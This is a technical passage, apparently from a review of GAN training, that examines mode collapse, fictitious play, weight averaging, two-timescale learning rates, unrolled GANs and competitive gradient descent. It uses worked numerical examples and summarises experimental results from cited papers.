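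Oliehoek and colleagues deliberately tested the method on mixtures of 9 and 16 Gaussians, where one can see directly what a generator has missed, rather than on images. The method missed no modes, while an ordinary GAN missed some, and in one task it used 1,463 parameters to the GAN's 7,653. It did not cover every mode fully, which they related to the generator's best response being a single point. Lowering the generator's learning rate spread its outputs more widely but also put some of them outside the data. They argued that even if every generator collapsed to a point, the method would in theory still converge by adding more and more points. This argument relies on computers storing numbers with finite precision, which makes the number of possible networks finite but enormous.

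*DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar procedure, the double oracle algorithm from game theory, to images. On a ring of eight clusters it found all eight, while a plain GAN found six. On CIFAR-10 it improved DCGAN's Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 37.66 to 22.25. It stored ten networks per player because training did not converge with five. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024) extended the framework to searching for network designs.

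Solving the game may account for only part of the improvement. Aung and colleagues also tried a version that uses fewer resources. It stores two networks per player and penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training, and it reached an FID of 21.50. Adding the same kind of penalty to an ordinary DCGAN, with no game to solve, lowered the FID to 25.51, which is about three quarters of the improvement.

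### When old discriminators make training worse

Metz and colleagues reported a contrary result in an appendix. They trained a generator on a ring of eight Gaussians against an ensemble of the most recent discriminators. They saw no improvement in stability with ensembles of 5, 20 or 50. They then kept the ensemble at five but spaced its members further apart, by up to 1,000 training steps. Training became less stable as the gaps grew, and some generators' outputs moved entirely outside the plotted area.

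They suggested that the system diverges because newer discriminators overcompensate for the mistakes of stored ones. A discriminator's scores are accurate only in regions where it has trained. Normally, if the generator moves into a region where the score is too high, the discriminator corrects the score on its next turn. A stored discriminator no longer learns, so the generator can keep exploiting its mistakes.

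Oliehoek and colleagues faced a related problem because their discriminators tended to overfit when trained as best responses. To counter this, they drew points uniformly from a box around the data, labelled them as fake, and added them to the discriminator's training set. These points lower the discriminator's scores in regions where neither real data nor generated samples have appeared, which is where a frozen discriminator is least reliable. This may partly explain why old discriminators did less harm in their experiments.

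Another difference is which network has a memory, meaning that it trains against past versions of the other. In the appendix experiment, the generator faced old discriminators, but the discriminator did not face old generators. In the constructed example with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose the generator maximises the average of log D over all past discriminators, while each discriminator responds only to the latest generator. The generator then produces all three outputs, but its long-run frequencies are about 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. To get the frequencies right, the discriminator's response has to depend on how often the generator has already made each output. Fictitious GAN gives both networks a memory, and it succeeded on the same kind of ring with a network design taken from Metz and colleagues.

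### Averaging weights is not averaging strategies

Averaging the weights of many generators into a single network saves storage, but it is not equivalent to picking one of the generators at random for each output. Suppose the data and the noise z both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The generators G(z) = z and G(z) = −z both reproduce the data distribution perfectly, and so does a random mixture of the two. But their weights, 1 and −1, average to 0, and the resulting generator, G(z) = 0, has collapsed completely to a single output.

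The theorems about fictitious play concern mixtures of strategies. For a GAN, that means averaging the distributions p_G, not the networks' weights. Averaging the weights approximates a useful average only if the networks are so similar that their outputs change almost linearly as the weights move from one network's values to another's.

Salimans and colleagues used a technique they called historical averaging, which adds a penalty to each network's loss during training for moving its weights away from their average over time. They described it as loosely inspired by fictitious play, but the penalty doesn't involve a best response to a past opponent. The technique found equilibria in some small games where ordinary gradient descent went into wide orbits.

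Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, left training unchanged but kept a separate copy of the generator with averaged weights. On a grid of 16 Gaussians, the ordinary generator dropped some modes and later recovered them, but dropped others in the meantime. The averaged copy covered the grid more evenly throughout. On CIFAR-10, an exponential average, which gives older weights progressively less influence, improved the FID from 16.84 to 12.56.

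An equal average over a long period helped much less, with an FID of 16.59, even though it left out the first 100,000 steps. It failed when it started from the first step. Yazıcı and colleagues attributed this to the generator's weights moving between different regions during training, so the average combines networks that have little in common. In fictitious play, by contrast, the old strategies keep the mixture diverse.

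Exponential averaging also doesn't remove the underlying oscillation. For a simple game in which the players circle around the equilibrium, Yazıcı and colleagues showed that the averaged weights circle it too, but much more closely. On ImageNet, a large and varied photo dataset, averaging improved the FID from 24.59 to 21.83, but most of the images remained unrecognisable. They concluded that averaging brings a cycling generator closer to a local optimum, which may be a poor one.

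## Does a single gradient step already push the generator towards a point?

In actual GAN training, the networks take small gradient steps instead of playing full best responses. Metz and colleagues nevertheless called each ordinary generator update a partial collapse. But Goodfellow and colleagues showed in Proposition 2 of their 2014 paper that p_G converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update and each update changes p_G by a small enough amount.

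The proof relies on the same linearity that makes the best response a point mass. For each fixed discriminator, V is linear in p_G. The generator's loss after the discriminator has responded is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. At any p_G, its slope is the slope of the linear function that touches it there, which is V with D = D*. A small step down that slope therefore reduces the loss, whose only minimum is at p_G = p_data.

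The proof doesn't specify how small the step must be. As noted for the Frank–Wolfe method, this loss has unbounded curvature, so a step that is safe near the solution may be far too large elsewhere. The proof also changes the probabilities in p_G directly, while training changes the parameters of a network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that a network introduces multiple critical points, and relied on neural networks' good performance in practice instead of a guarantee.

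### Danskin's theorem

A small change to the generator affects its loss against the optimal discriminator D* both directly, by changing V, and indirectly, by changing D*. Danskin's theorem (1967) implies that the indirect effect is zero to first order, because V is flat in D at its maximum and a slight shift in D* leaves it almost unchanged. The gradient of the loss is therefore the gradient of V with the discriminator held fixed at D*. The theorem requires some regularity, such as a smooth V and a unique optimal discriminator.

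Suppose the data consist of A and B in equal parts and the generator makes A 60% of the time. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.455 and B at 0.556, and the generator's loss is −1.376. As the generator shifts probability from A to B, the loss initially falls at a rate of 0.205 per unit of probability, whether the discriminator stays fixed or responds. After that, the loss keeps falling linearly if the discriminator is fixed, reaching −1.499 when the generator makes only B. If the discriminator responds, the loss reaches its minimum of −1.386 at an even split, then rises to −0.955 when the generator makes only B.

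Metz and colleagues cited the theorem themselves. They split the generator's full gradient into a direct part, which ordinary training uses, and a part for the discriminator's reaction, which they said discourages collapse. They also noted that the reaction part goes to zero as the discriminator approaches its optimum. Ordinary training against an optimal discriminator therefore uses the full gradient. Their claim of partial collapse and Proposition 2 concern the same gradient, and the outcome depends on how far the generator follows it before the discriminator changes. When the discriminator is not optimal, the reaction part is generally not zero, and their unrolling method estimates it.

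### A frozen and a refreshed discriminator

In another constructed example, the data follow the standard Gaussian N(0,1), and the generator is G(z) = sz, where z is also standard Gaussian. The only parameter, s, is the standard deviation of the outputs, so s = 1 reproduces the data and s = 0 is complete collapse. The generator maximises the average logit of the discriminator's score, log(D/(1 − D)). This objective is the sum of the rewards from the original and non-saturating losses, and keeps the arithmetic simple.

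Let s start at 2, so that the outputs are twice as spread out as the data. The logit of the optimal discriminator is log(p_data(x)/p_G(x)), which works out to

−(3/8)x² + log 2.

It is highest at x = 0, so the generator's best response is to make only 0. Averaged over the outputs of a generator with parameter s, the logit is −(3/8)s² + log 2, which has a slope of −(3/4)s. With a step size of 0.1, each generator step multiplies s by 0.925 for as long as the discriminator stays frozen. If the discriminator instead returns to its optimum before every step, the update becomes

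s ← s + 0.1(1/s − s).

| Generator steps | s with D frozen | s with D refreshed every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The first step is the same in both columns. It brings the generator closer to a point mass, but also closer to the data, because the outputs are too spread out and have to move inwards. With a frozen discriminator, s is almost exactly correct at the ninth step, but then continues towards zero because the scores still reflect the earlier generator with s = 2.

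Why does refreshing the discriminator stop the collapse? Against D*, the average logit equals −KL(p_G‖p_data), which is the average of log p_data over the generator's outputs plus the entropy of p_G. A refreshed discriminator therefore provides the entropy bonus discussed earlier, with a weight of 1. In this example the entropy is log s plus a constant, and its slope, 1/s, grows without limit as the outputs crowd together. The frozen discriminator replaces log s with s²/8 plus a constant. The two have the same slope at s = 2, but the slope of s²/8 shrinks to nothing as s approaches zero, just when the generator most needs a force to keep its outputs apart. (Danskin's theorem does not cover the logit objective directly, since it differs from V. The indirect effect still cancels, because the changes in the generator's probabilities must add up to zero.)

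Between these extremes, suppose the discriminator returns to its optimum once every k generator steps. Near the solution, each period of k steps multiplies the error in s by about 1 − 0.2k. With k = 5, the error almost vanishes after one period, which is faster than refreshing the discriminator at every step. With k between 5 and 10, the generator overshoots but still settles. With k = 12, it oscillates without collapsing, and s ends up alternating between about 0.76 and 1.77. With k = 20, s falls from 2 to 0.42 in the first period and rises above 800 in the second.

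To converge near the solution, the step size multiplied by the number of steps between refreshes has to stay below 1. Refreshing every step is therefore not enough if the steps are too large. With a step size of 1, the update turns s into 1/s, and the generator alternates between 2 and 1/2 forever.

If s starts at 0.5 instead, the first step widens the distribution to s = 0.65 rather than pushing the generator towards a point. The outputs are too concentrated, so the logit of D* is (3/2)x² plus a constant, which rises in both directions away from 0. A refreshed discriminator again brings s to 1, but with a frozen one, s grows by 30% per step without limit and passes 6 after ten steps.

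So Metz and colleagues' description doesn't correctly describe the direction of every update. Even when an update does narrow the distribution, that may be the correct change. The delta-function argument describes where a generator ends up if it keeps following an outdated discriminator.

### The outputs as moving particles

In the Gaussian example, each step moves an output at x by the step size times −x + x/s², the slope of the refreshed discriminator's logit at x. The first term pulls the output towards where real data are densest, and the second pushes it away from where the generator's own outputs are densest. This push gets stronger as the outputs crowd together and s shrinks, but if the discriminator is frozen at s = 2, the push stays at x/4.

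Mathematicians call this kind of motion a Wasserstein gradient flow if every output moves continuously in the direction that most quickly reduces a chosen distance or divergence from the data. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (Yang, 2022) uses such flows to study GAN training without specifying a generator network. Proposition 2 allows the generator to move probability from A to B however far apart they are, but in a flow each output must move continuously from A to B, following the slope at each point.

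Yang analysed a one-dimensional flow that reduces the squared Wasserstein distance, the version that averages squared distances. Each output moves towards the position that the optimal transport plan assigns it. Outputs that start in the same place move towards the average of their destinations, so they never separate. Yang proved that the flow converges to the data if and only if the initial distribution has a density, which means that no single point has positive probability. The flow can also stop at distributions that have partly collapsed onto a point, but an arbitrarily small change to such a generator can reduce the loss.

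In this idealised setting, gradient training does not cause collapse, but it cannot undo an existing one. The result doesn't carry over directly to a real GAN, because the generator's shared weights make its outputs move together and the discriminator is rarely optimal.

### When the discriminator lags behind

A weaker guarantee holds when the discriminator is only approximately optimal. Jin and colleagues assumed a smooth payoff and a second player (here the discriminator) whose response always comes within a small error ε of the best possible payoff. They proved that gradient descent on the first player's parameters then reaches points where that player's loss against a best response is nearly flat, apart from an error proportional to ε. Unlike Proposition 2, this result applies to network parameters, but the generator need not reproduce the data at such a point.

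In practice, an optimal discriminator may be hard to achieve. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, calls it an unrealistic assumption because nobody has access to the densities in its formula.

A second example from Yang shows how a delay can lead to collapse even when the discriminator is not frozen. The data and the noise are both uniform between 0 and 1, the generator multiplies the noise by a, and the critic has a single parameter b. When b is positive, the critic gives higher scores to outputs near 0. Both networks learn at the same speed by continuous gradient steps, starting from b = 0. If a starts at 2.5, the outputs are too spread out, so b rises and a falls. But b keeps rising until a reaches the correct value of 1, so b is at its highest when it should be zero. As a result, a continues to fall past 1 and reaches 0, where all outputs are the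 same.

Without a penalty on b, the generator collapses from any starting value above 2. A penalty on large b widens the range of safe starting values, and if b is always at its penalised optimum, training converges from any start except a = 0. The collapse also depends on the critic's shape. Yang used |x|, which has a sharp corner at 0, so the force on the generator doesn't weaken as a approaches 0. The smooth function x² makes the force weaken near 0, but finite step sizes can still make the swings grow, and if the penalty is very weak, a eventually becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

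Li, Madry and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, compared optimal and gradient-trained discriminators on a problem in which the generator can lose a mode. The data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, each with standard deviation 1. The generator has the same form, and training adjusts its two means. The discriminator picks two intervals and outputs 1 inside them and 0 outside. The best such discriminator measures the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the data and the generator assign to any one set of outputs.

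They proved that the generator converges to the data to any desired accuracy if the discriminator is optimal at each step, the generator's steps are small enough, and its two means start apart. Their proof also bears directly on the claim of partial collapse, because it shows that if the means are at least a small distance δ apart before a step, they are still at least δ apart after it.

Li and colleagues then ran the training from a grid of starting means, with 120 random initial discriminators for each. They counted a run as successful if the total variation distance was below 0.1 after 3,000 steps. With the optimal discriminator, training succeeded from every start except those where the two means were equal, which no method can separate. When the discriminator took gradient steps instead, most runs failed, and some oscillated wildly before the two means merged. With five unrolled discriminator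 steps, runs succeeded more often, but many still failed.

Training the discriminator for longer doesn't necessarily help, because the discriminator can get stuck, which Li and colleagues called discriminator collapse. Suppose that one of its intervals lies entirely where the generator's density is higher than the data's. The interval should move elsewhere, but shrinking it raises the discriminator's payoff immediately, so gradient steps shrink it to zero length. It can then never reopen, and it no longer affects the generator. In one example, this happened even when the generator stayed fixed. Danskin's theorem requires the true maximum over discriminators, so it doesn't apply when the discriminator is stuck short of that maximum.

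A discriminator with two movable intervals has only four parameters, and a neural network has many more ways to improve, so we can't infer from the experiment how often image GANs fail for this reason. But the experiment shows that gradient training can lose a mode in a problem where small steps provably avoid collapse when the same generator is trained against an optimal discriminator.

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) argued in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that, as the generated data get closer to the real data, a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step cannot keep the discriminator optimal on its training examples if both networks have the same learning rate. Their proof uses one real point, one generated point and a linear critic as the discriminator. The critic's weights must grow in inverse proportion to the distance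 between the points to keep their scores a fixed amount apart. But the critic's gradient shrinks with that distance, while the generator's gradient grows with the critic's weights. Each time the distance halves, the critic needs to gain twice as much weight with steps half as large, which takes about four times as many steps.

"Optimal" in this result only means that the discriminator separates the particular real and generated examples in the training set, which is almost always possible even if both come from the same distribution. The theoretical optimum D* approaches 1/2 everywhere as the distributions get closer, so its scores for the two points don't need to stay apart. Thanh-Tung and colleagues considered it an advantage that a fixed number of steps fails to reach the training-set optimum, because a discriminator at that optimum has memorised the examples.

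### How much faster should the discriminator learn?

Giving the discriminator a higher learning rate can reduce the lag. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed separate learning rates for the two networks. Its argument, like that of the 2014 paper, relies on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up. If the generator moves too fast, it keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before making use of what the discriminator learned in the old ones.

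They proved that training converges to a local equilibrium under several assumptions. The important ones are:

- Both learning rates shrink over time, and the generator's becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's.
- For each generator, the discriminator's training has a stable endpoint, and this endpoint changes smoothly with the generator.
- When the discriminator is always at that endpoint, the generator's training has a stable endpoint too.
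- The gradients change smoothly, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation function.

The theorem assumes that the generator would converge against a fully trained discriminator, and it doesn't guarantee that the resulting equilibrium includes all the modes. Heusel and colleagues nevertheless reported better results than with ordinary training on four image datasets and one text dataset. They also warned against inferring a network's speed directly from its learning rate. A generator with the higher learning rate may still disturb the discriminator only slightly, because the same change in parameters can have very different effects in the two networks.

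Jin and colleagues asked where training with unequal speeds can settle. They defined a local minimax point as a pair of strategies that meets two conditions. The second player cannot gain from a small change, and the first player cannot gain from a small change once the second has made a small adjustment in response. A simple example is the payoff

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²,

where x belongs to the minimising player and y to the maximising one. At x = y = 0, the minimising player can lower the payoff to −1 by moving to x = 1, so this is not an equilibrium. But the other player's best response is then y = 2.5, which raises the payoff to 5.25. A generator that drops a mode is in a similar position, since it gains only until the discriminator reacts.

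In this example, very small gradient steps lead to (0, 0) if the maximising player learns faster. The two players circle the point if they learn at equal speeds, and spiral away from it if the minimising player learns faster. For general payoffs, Jin and colleagues proved that as the maximising player's relative speed grows without limit, the stable points of training become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases.

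An infinite speed ratio is impractical, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020) showed in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite one is enough. Each strict local minimax point has a threshold ratio above which training that starts nearby converges to it. In the example above, the threshold is 1. Each stable point that is not a strict local minimax point becomes unstable at a high enough ratio. The thresholds vary from point to point, so there is no universal setting for a GAN. These results apply only to training that starts close to a solution, and don't establish whether a generator that starts elsewhere will reach one. Fiez and Ratliff also found that, with a gradient penalty, local convergence holds at any speed ratio, under assumptions that include a generator able to match the data.

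The word "strict" excludes cases that matter for GANs. A faster discriminator helps if its payoff has a curved peak that it can settle on. In Yang's example without a penalty, the critic's payoff is a straight line in b, so it has no such peak. Speeding up the critic makes the swings faster but doesn't change their size, so a generator that starts at 2.5 collapses at every speed ratio. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows more generally that gradient training with two speeds avoids some local minimax points that are not strict, and analyses a modified update rule for finding them.

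Even when the discriminator has an optimum, it may not move smoothly as the generator changes. Yang, Meng and Karniadakis (2021), in *Measure-conditional Discriminator with Stationary Optimum for GANs and Statistical Distance Surrogates*, considered a generator that only has to shift a Gaussian distribution to the right position. The critic is linear, and each of its weights must stay between −c and c. The optimal weight is c if the generator is slightly too far to the left and −c if it is slightly too far to the right, so it jumps across its entire range when the generator crosses the correct position. In their test with c = 10, both networks oscillated under ordinary gradient training. This case violates Heusel and colleagues' assumption that the endpoint changes smoothly. Even if the critic reached its new optimum at every step, the generator would keep moving back and forth across the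 correct position, though small steps would keep it close.

On a finite dataset, a discriminator can also stay too close to its optimum. Thanh-Tung and colleagues trained GANs on eight Gaussian clusters and found that a discriminator with three times the generator's learning rate kept developing very steep slopes throughout training. With equal learning rates, steep slopes appeared only sometimes. If a generated point lies very close to a real one, the slope between them can be so steep that the generated point's gradient outweighs those from the rest of the batch. The generator's next update moves many outputs in the same direction, towards that one real example. But a discriminator that perfectly separates real from generated points may give almost no gradient at the generated points.

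## Does training improve when the generator anticipates the discriminator's reaction?

If GANs collapse because the generator is trained as if the discriminator were fixed, then training it to account for the discriminator's reaction should reduce collapse. Metz and colleagues developed unrolling to do this, and it is the most direct test of the delta-function argument. Before each generator update, unrolling simulates K training steps of the discriminator and computes the generator's gradient through those steps.

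### How unrolling changes the generator's loss

Let f(θ_G, θ_D) be the value of the game as a function of the two networks' parameters. The simulation starts from the discriminator's current parameters, θ_D⁰ = θ_D, and each step moves them up the gradient of f with step size η:

θ_D^(k+1) = θ_D^k + η · ∂f(θ_G, θ_D^k)/∂θ_D^k.

The generator then minimises a surrogate loss, which uses the discriminator as it would be after K steps:

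f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_D^K(θ_G, θ_D)).

After the generator's update, the algorithm discards the simulated parameters, and the actual discriminator takes one ordinary step. Setting K = 0 gives standard training. As K goes to infinity, f_K approaches the generator's loss against the best discriminator, provided that the simulated steps reach that discriminator and not just a local optimum.

The generator's parameters enter f_K both directly and through the simulated steps, so the gradient (equation 12 in the paper) has two terms:

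df_K/dθ_G = ∂f(θ_G, θ_D^K)/∂θ_G + [∂f(θ_G, θ_D^K)/∂θ_D^K] · [dθ_D^K/dθ_G].

The direct term is the ordinary generator gradient, computed with the simulated discriminator's scores. The reaction term measures how a change in the generator would alter those scores. Suppose a generator of handwritten digits starts to make more 7s because they score highest. The simulated discriminator then lowers its score for 7s, and the reaction term adds the effect of this drop to the gradient, which opposes the shift toward 7s. The loss is no longer an average of fixed scores, so the proof that a point mass is the best response does not apply.

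At K = 0 the reaction term is zero because the discriminator's current parameters don't depend on the generator's next update. The term also vanishes as K goes to infinity, by Danskin's theorem, because the simulated discriminator reaches its optimum.

As a constructed example of what happens in between, let the payoff be f(x, y) = xy − y²/2, where the generator chooses x to lower f and the discriminator chooses y to raise it. The discriminator's best response is y = x, which gives the generator a loss of x²/2 and a gradient of x. Let η = 0.1, x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the discriminator has not yet reacted. The correct gradient at x = 1 is 1.

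| Simulated steps K | Direct term | Reaction term | Whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Five steps with both terms give the same gradient as ten steps with the direct term alone. After K simulated steps, the remaining error is (1 − η)^K for the direct term and (1 − η)^(2K) for the whole gradient, so including the reaction term has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. This holds for any quadratic payoff with a peak in y, if the simulated discriminator takes plain gradient steps.

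One can also skip the simulation. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) treats the generator as the leader in a sequential, or Stackelberg, game. Its update uses a formula for how the discriminator's optimum shifts when the generator changes:

∂f/∂x − (∂f/∂y) · (∂²f/∂y²)⁻¹ · ∂²f/∂y∂x.

In the example, this gives the correct gradient of 1 immediately. The paper proves that in zero-sum games with a much faster follower, this training can settle stably only at local solutions of the sequential game. The formula requires the discriminator's payoff to have a curved peak, and for a neural network it involves inverting a very large matrix.

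### From a ring of Gaussians to photographs

Metz and colleagues first trained a small GAN on eight narrow Gaussian clusters in a ring. With standard training, the generator put significant probability on only one cluster at a time and moved around the ring without settling. With ten unrolling steps, it quickly spread out and converged to the data.

They then paired a convolutional discriminator with a recurrent generator, which drew each handwritten digit column by column in 28 steps. Without unrolling, the generator collapsed and cycled through digit-like blobs. With 20 unrolling steps, its samples appeared to cover the whole dataset, though they judged this by eye.

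Stacked MNIST allows an actual count of modes. Each image combines three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier read the digits in 25,600 generated images. A perfect generator would make each combination about 26 times, so chance alone would hardly ever leave one out. The table gives the number of combinations found, with standard errors:

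| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | 0 steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 ± 20.7 | 65.4 ± 34.8 | 236.4 ± 63.3 | 327.2 ± 74.7 |
| One half | 628.0 ± 140.9 | 523.6 ± 55.8 | 732.0 ± 45.0 | 817.4 ± 37.9 |

The drop at one step with the larger discriminator is within the margin of error. The frequencies of the combinations also came closer to those in the data. The KL divergence from the generator's distribution to the data fell from 5.99 to 4.66 with the smaller discriminator and from 2.58 to 1.43 with the larger one. Since unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small, Metz and colleagues suggested that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity.

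The experiment used small networks because "reasonably sized models" covered all 1,000 combinations even without unrolling. It therefore shows that unrolling can help a GAN with a weak discriminator, but not that standard training generally drops modes on this dataset.

The results for digits in random colours were less consistent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and real colours, where lower is better, was as follows:

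| Network size | 0 steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| One half | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| Full | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

A single step made the colours less accurate at every network size, and Metz and colleagues suspected that oscillation was the cause. Five steps helped at every size, but ten were no better than none for the smallest networks.

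"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" tests for dropped modes on CIFAR-10 by taking images from the training set and searching, for each one, for the noise vector whose output is closest to it. A generator that has dropped a mode should be unable to reproduce images from that mode. The average squared error per pixel was 0.0231 without unrolling and 0.0181 with ten unrolling steps, each with a margin of about 0.002. The difference was much clearer when the settings were compared image by image. Of the four settings (0, 1, 5 and 10 steps), ten steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images and no unrolling for fewer than 1%. The search only tests whether a generator can make an image, not how often it does, but distances between random pairs of generated images also became more like those between real photographs as the number of steps increased. Samples from the four settings looked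 about equally good.

### Is it the anticipation or a better discriminator?

Unrolling trains the generator against a more up-to-date discriminator and adds the reaction term. Metz and colleagues separated these two effects in Appendix B.2 by blocking the gradient through the simulated steps, which leaves only the direct term.

On the ring of Gaussians, training became stable with three unrolling steps, with or without the reaction term. The suspected reason was that the discriminator was already close to its optimum at every generator step, where the reaction term is nearly zero. To test this, the generator was updated five times for each discriminator update. Training then required five unrolling steps with the reaction term and ten without it. This factor of two agrees with the constructed example, but it is approximate because the experiment tried only a few numbers of unrolling steps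 and used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps.

The ring experiment is evidence that an outdated discriminator causes the cycling, but the generator doesn't need to anticipate the discriminator's reaction if the discriminator is up to date. Training the discriminator for K actual steps before each generator step would also give the generator only the direct term. Metz and colleagues did not report the same comparison for Stacked MNIST, the coloured digits or CIFAR-10, so the gains there may come mostly from the more up-to-date discriminator.

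The computation needed for each training step increases linearly with K. Metz and colleagues suggested that it might be enough to compute how one simulated step changes the gradient and then exaggerate that change. They had some positive initial results but left the idea for further work.

### Tests by other groups

*VEEGAN* (2017), which introduced a competing method, tested unrolled GANs with five unrolling steps on several datasets. It counted a generated point as good if it lay within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre. On a ring of eight Gaussians, the unrolled GAN covered 7.6 clusters on average and the plain GAN only one, but just 35.6% of the unrolled GAN's points were good, compared with 99.3% of the plain GAN's. On a grid of 25 clusters, the unrolled GAN covered 23.6 with only 16% good points, because it scattered its output so widely that some points landed near almost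 every cluster. On ten clusters in 1,200 dimensions, it covered none, while the plain GAN covered 1.6.

The unrolled GAN also did worse than a plain DCGAN on images. It produced 48.7 combinations on Stacked MNIST, against 99 for the DCGAN, and had a larger reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 (0.013 against 0.008). *VEEGAN* used a different architecture from Metz and colleagues and reported that unrolling made training "a few orders of magnitude slower". Better settings might have improved the unrolled GAN's results, but they show that adding five unrolling steps to an existing GAN does not reliably increase the diversity of its samples.

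*PacGAN* (2017) retrained the Stacked MNIST networks of Metz and colleagues, but only without unrolling. Over 50 runs for each discriminator size, it found 78.5 combinations with the smaller discriminator (originally 30.6) and 487.7 with the larger one (originally 628.0). Against these new baselines, ten unrolling steps improve coverage about fourfold instead of tenfold with the smaller discriminator, and one step no longer lowers coverage with the larger one. The comparison is rough because *PacGAN* reports a training time five times as long.

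*PacGAN* shows the discriminator several outputs together. This method reached up to 667.4 and 866.6 combinations, more than ten unrolling steps did. But these figures also come from the longer training, and the paper's results for unrolled GANs are copied from Metz and colleagues, not from new runs.

### When both networks look ahead

In unrolling, only the generator's update accounts for the other network's reaction. *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) proposed a method in which both networks' updates do.

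An ordinary gradient step is the best move in a simplified game. Each player approximates the payoff by a linear function, pays a penalty for long steps and assumes that the other player stands still. Competitive gradient descent adds a term for how the two moves interact, and both players then make the equilibrium moves of this local game. In a zero-sum game where x belongs to the minimising player, that player's step is

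Δx = −η (I + η² D_xy D_yx)⁻¹ (∇_x f + η D_xy ∇_y f).

Here ∇_x f and ∇_y f are the players' ordinary gradients, D_xy is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, D_yx is its transpose and I is the identity matrix. The term η D_xy ∇_y f accounts for an ordinary gradient step by the opponent. The inverse matrix accounts for the opponent's own anticipation, the response to that, and so on. A single unrolling step adds the same term, about twice as large, but has no equivalent of the inverse matrix.

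In the game f = αxy, each ordinary simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η²α², so the players spiral outwards. Each step of competitive gradient descent divides it by the same number, so the players spiral inwards, and a stronger interaction between them (a larger α) speeds up convergence. Schäfer and Anandkumar proved a more general result of this kind for training that starts near a suitable solution.

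Schäfer and Anandkumar tested competitive gradient descent on a GAN with data from two Gaussian clusters in a plane, comparing it with three other modified gradient methods, including optimistic updates. With all four methods, the generator at first cycled between the two clusters. With competitive gradient descent, it then split its output roughly evenly between them at each of four step sizes from 0.005 to 0.4. With the other methods, training eventually diverged at all four step sizes, and reducing the step size to 0.001 didn't help. They acknowledged that careful tuning might make the other methods work.

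Each update takes more computation because a solver has to approximate the inverse matrix in several rounds. By their count, an update requires four forward passes plus two for each round of the solver, compared with two for optimistic updates. On a covariance estimation problem, their method was still more than twice as fast overall because it remained stable with larger steps.

Kishan (2020), in *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"*, replicated most of these results, including the two-cluster result. He also reported that the method failed on f = 3xy with η = 0.2 when the players started on the line y = 5x/3. By the formula, this can't happen in exact arithmetic, because the distance shrinks from any starting point. On exactly that line, the method gives the maximising player a step of zero, so the cause may be numerical, such as a division by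 zero in the solver.

### Can full minimax training make a GAN worse?

Metz and colleagues considered the loss against an optimal discriminator ideal but impractical to compute. In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) argued that this loss is the wrong target, and presented their case as a dilemma.

An unrestricted discriminator can memorise the real examples, and the generator's loss is then at its maximum however good the generated images are. Limiting the discriminator's slope avoids this but requires a measure of how similar two images are. The usual measure, the distance between pixel values, does not match how similar images look to people. In one example, slightly warping a picture with rough textures changed its pixels greatly, but the change was invisible.

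They concluded that GANs work because of how the two networks train together. By implicit competitive regularization they mean that joint training can be stable at points where training one network alone would not be. They count both simultaneous and alternating updates as joint training. Their simplest example is the payoff

f(x, y) = x² + 10xy + y²,

which x minimises and y maximises. For any fixed x, the maximising player can raise the payoff without limit, so the minimax problem has no solution. Yet if x learns with a step size of 0.09 and y with 0.01, both settle at 0. Any move by y away from 0 leads x to move in a way that makes y's move costly. With equal step sizes of 0.03 the players slowly diverge, and when y is the faster player they diverge quickly. Unlike in the earlier example with unequal learning rates, a faster maximising player does harm here, because its payoff has no peak.

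To look for the same effect in a real GAN, Schäfer and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits for 9,000 steps, until it made good images. They then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, whose loss soon fell almost to zero. When they instead kept training both, the loss stayed roughly stable for the same number of steps, though it would have diverged eventually. The over-trained discriminator was also easy to exploit, since a few generator steps against it raised its loss sharply, while steps against the original discriminator raised that one's loss only slowly.

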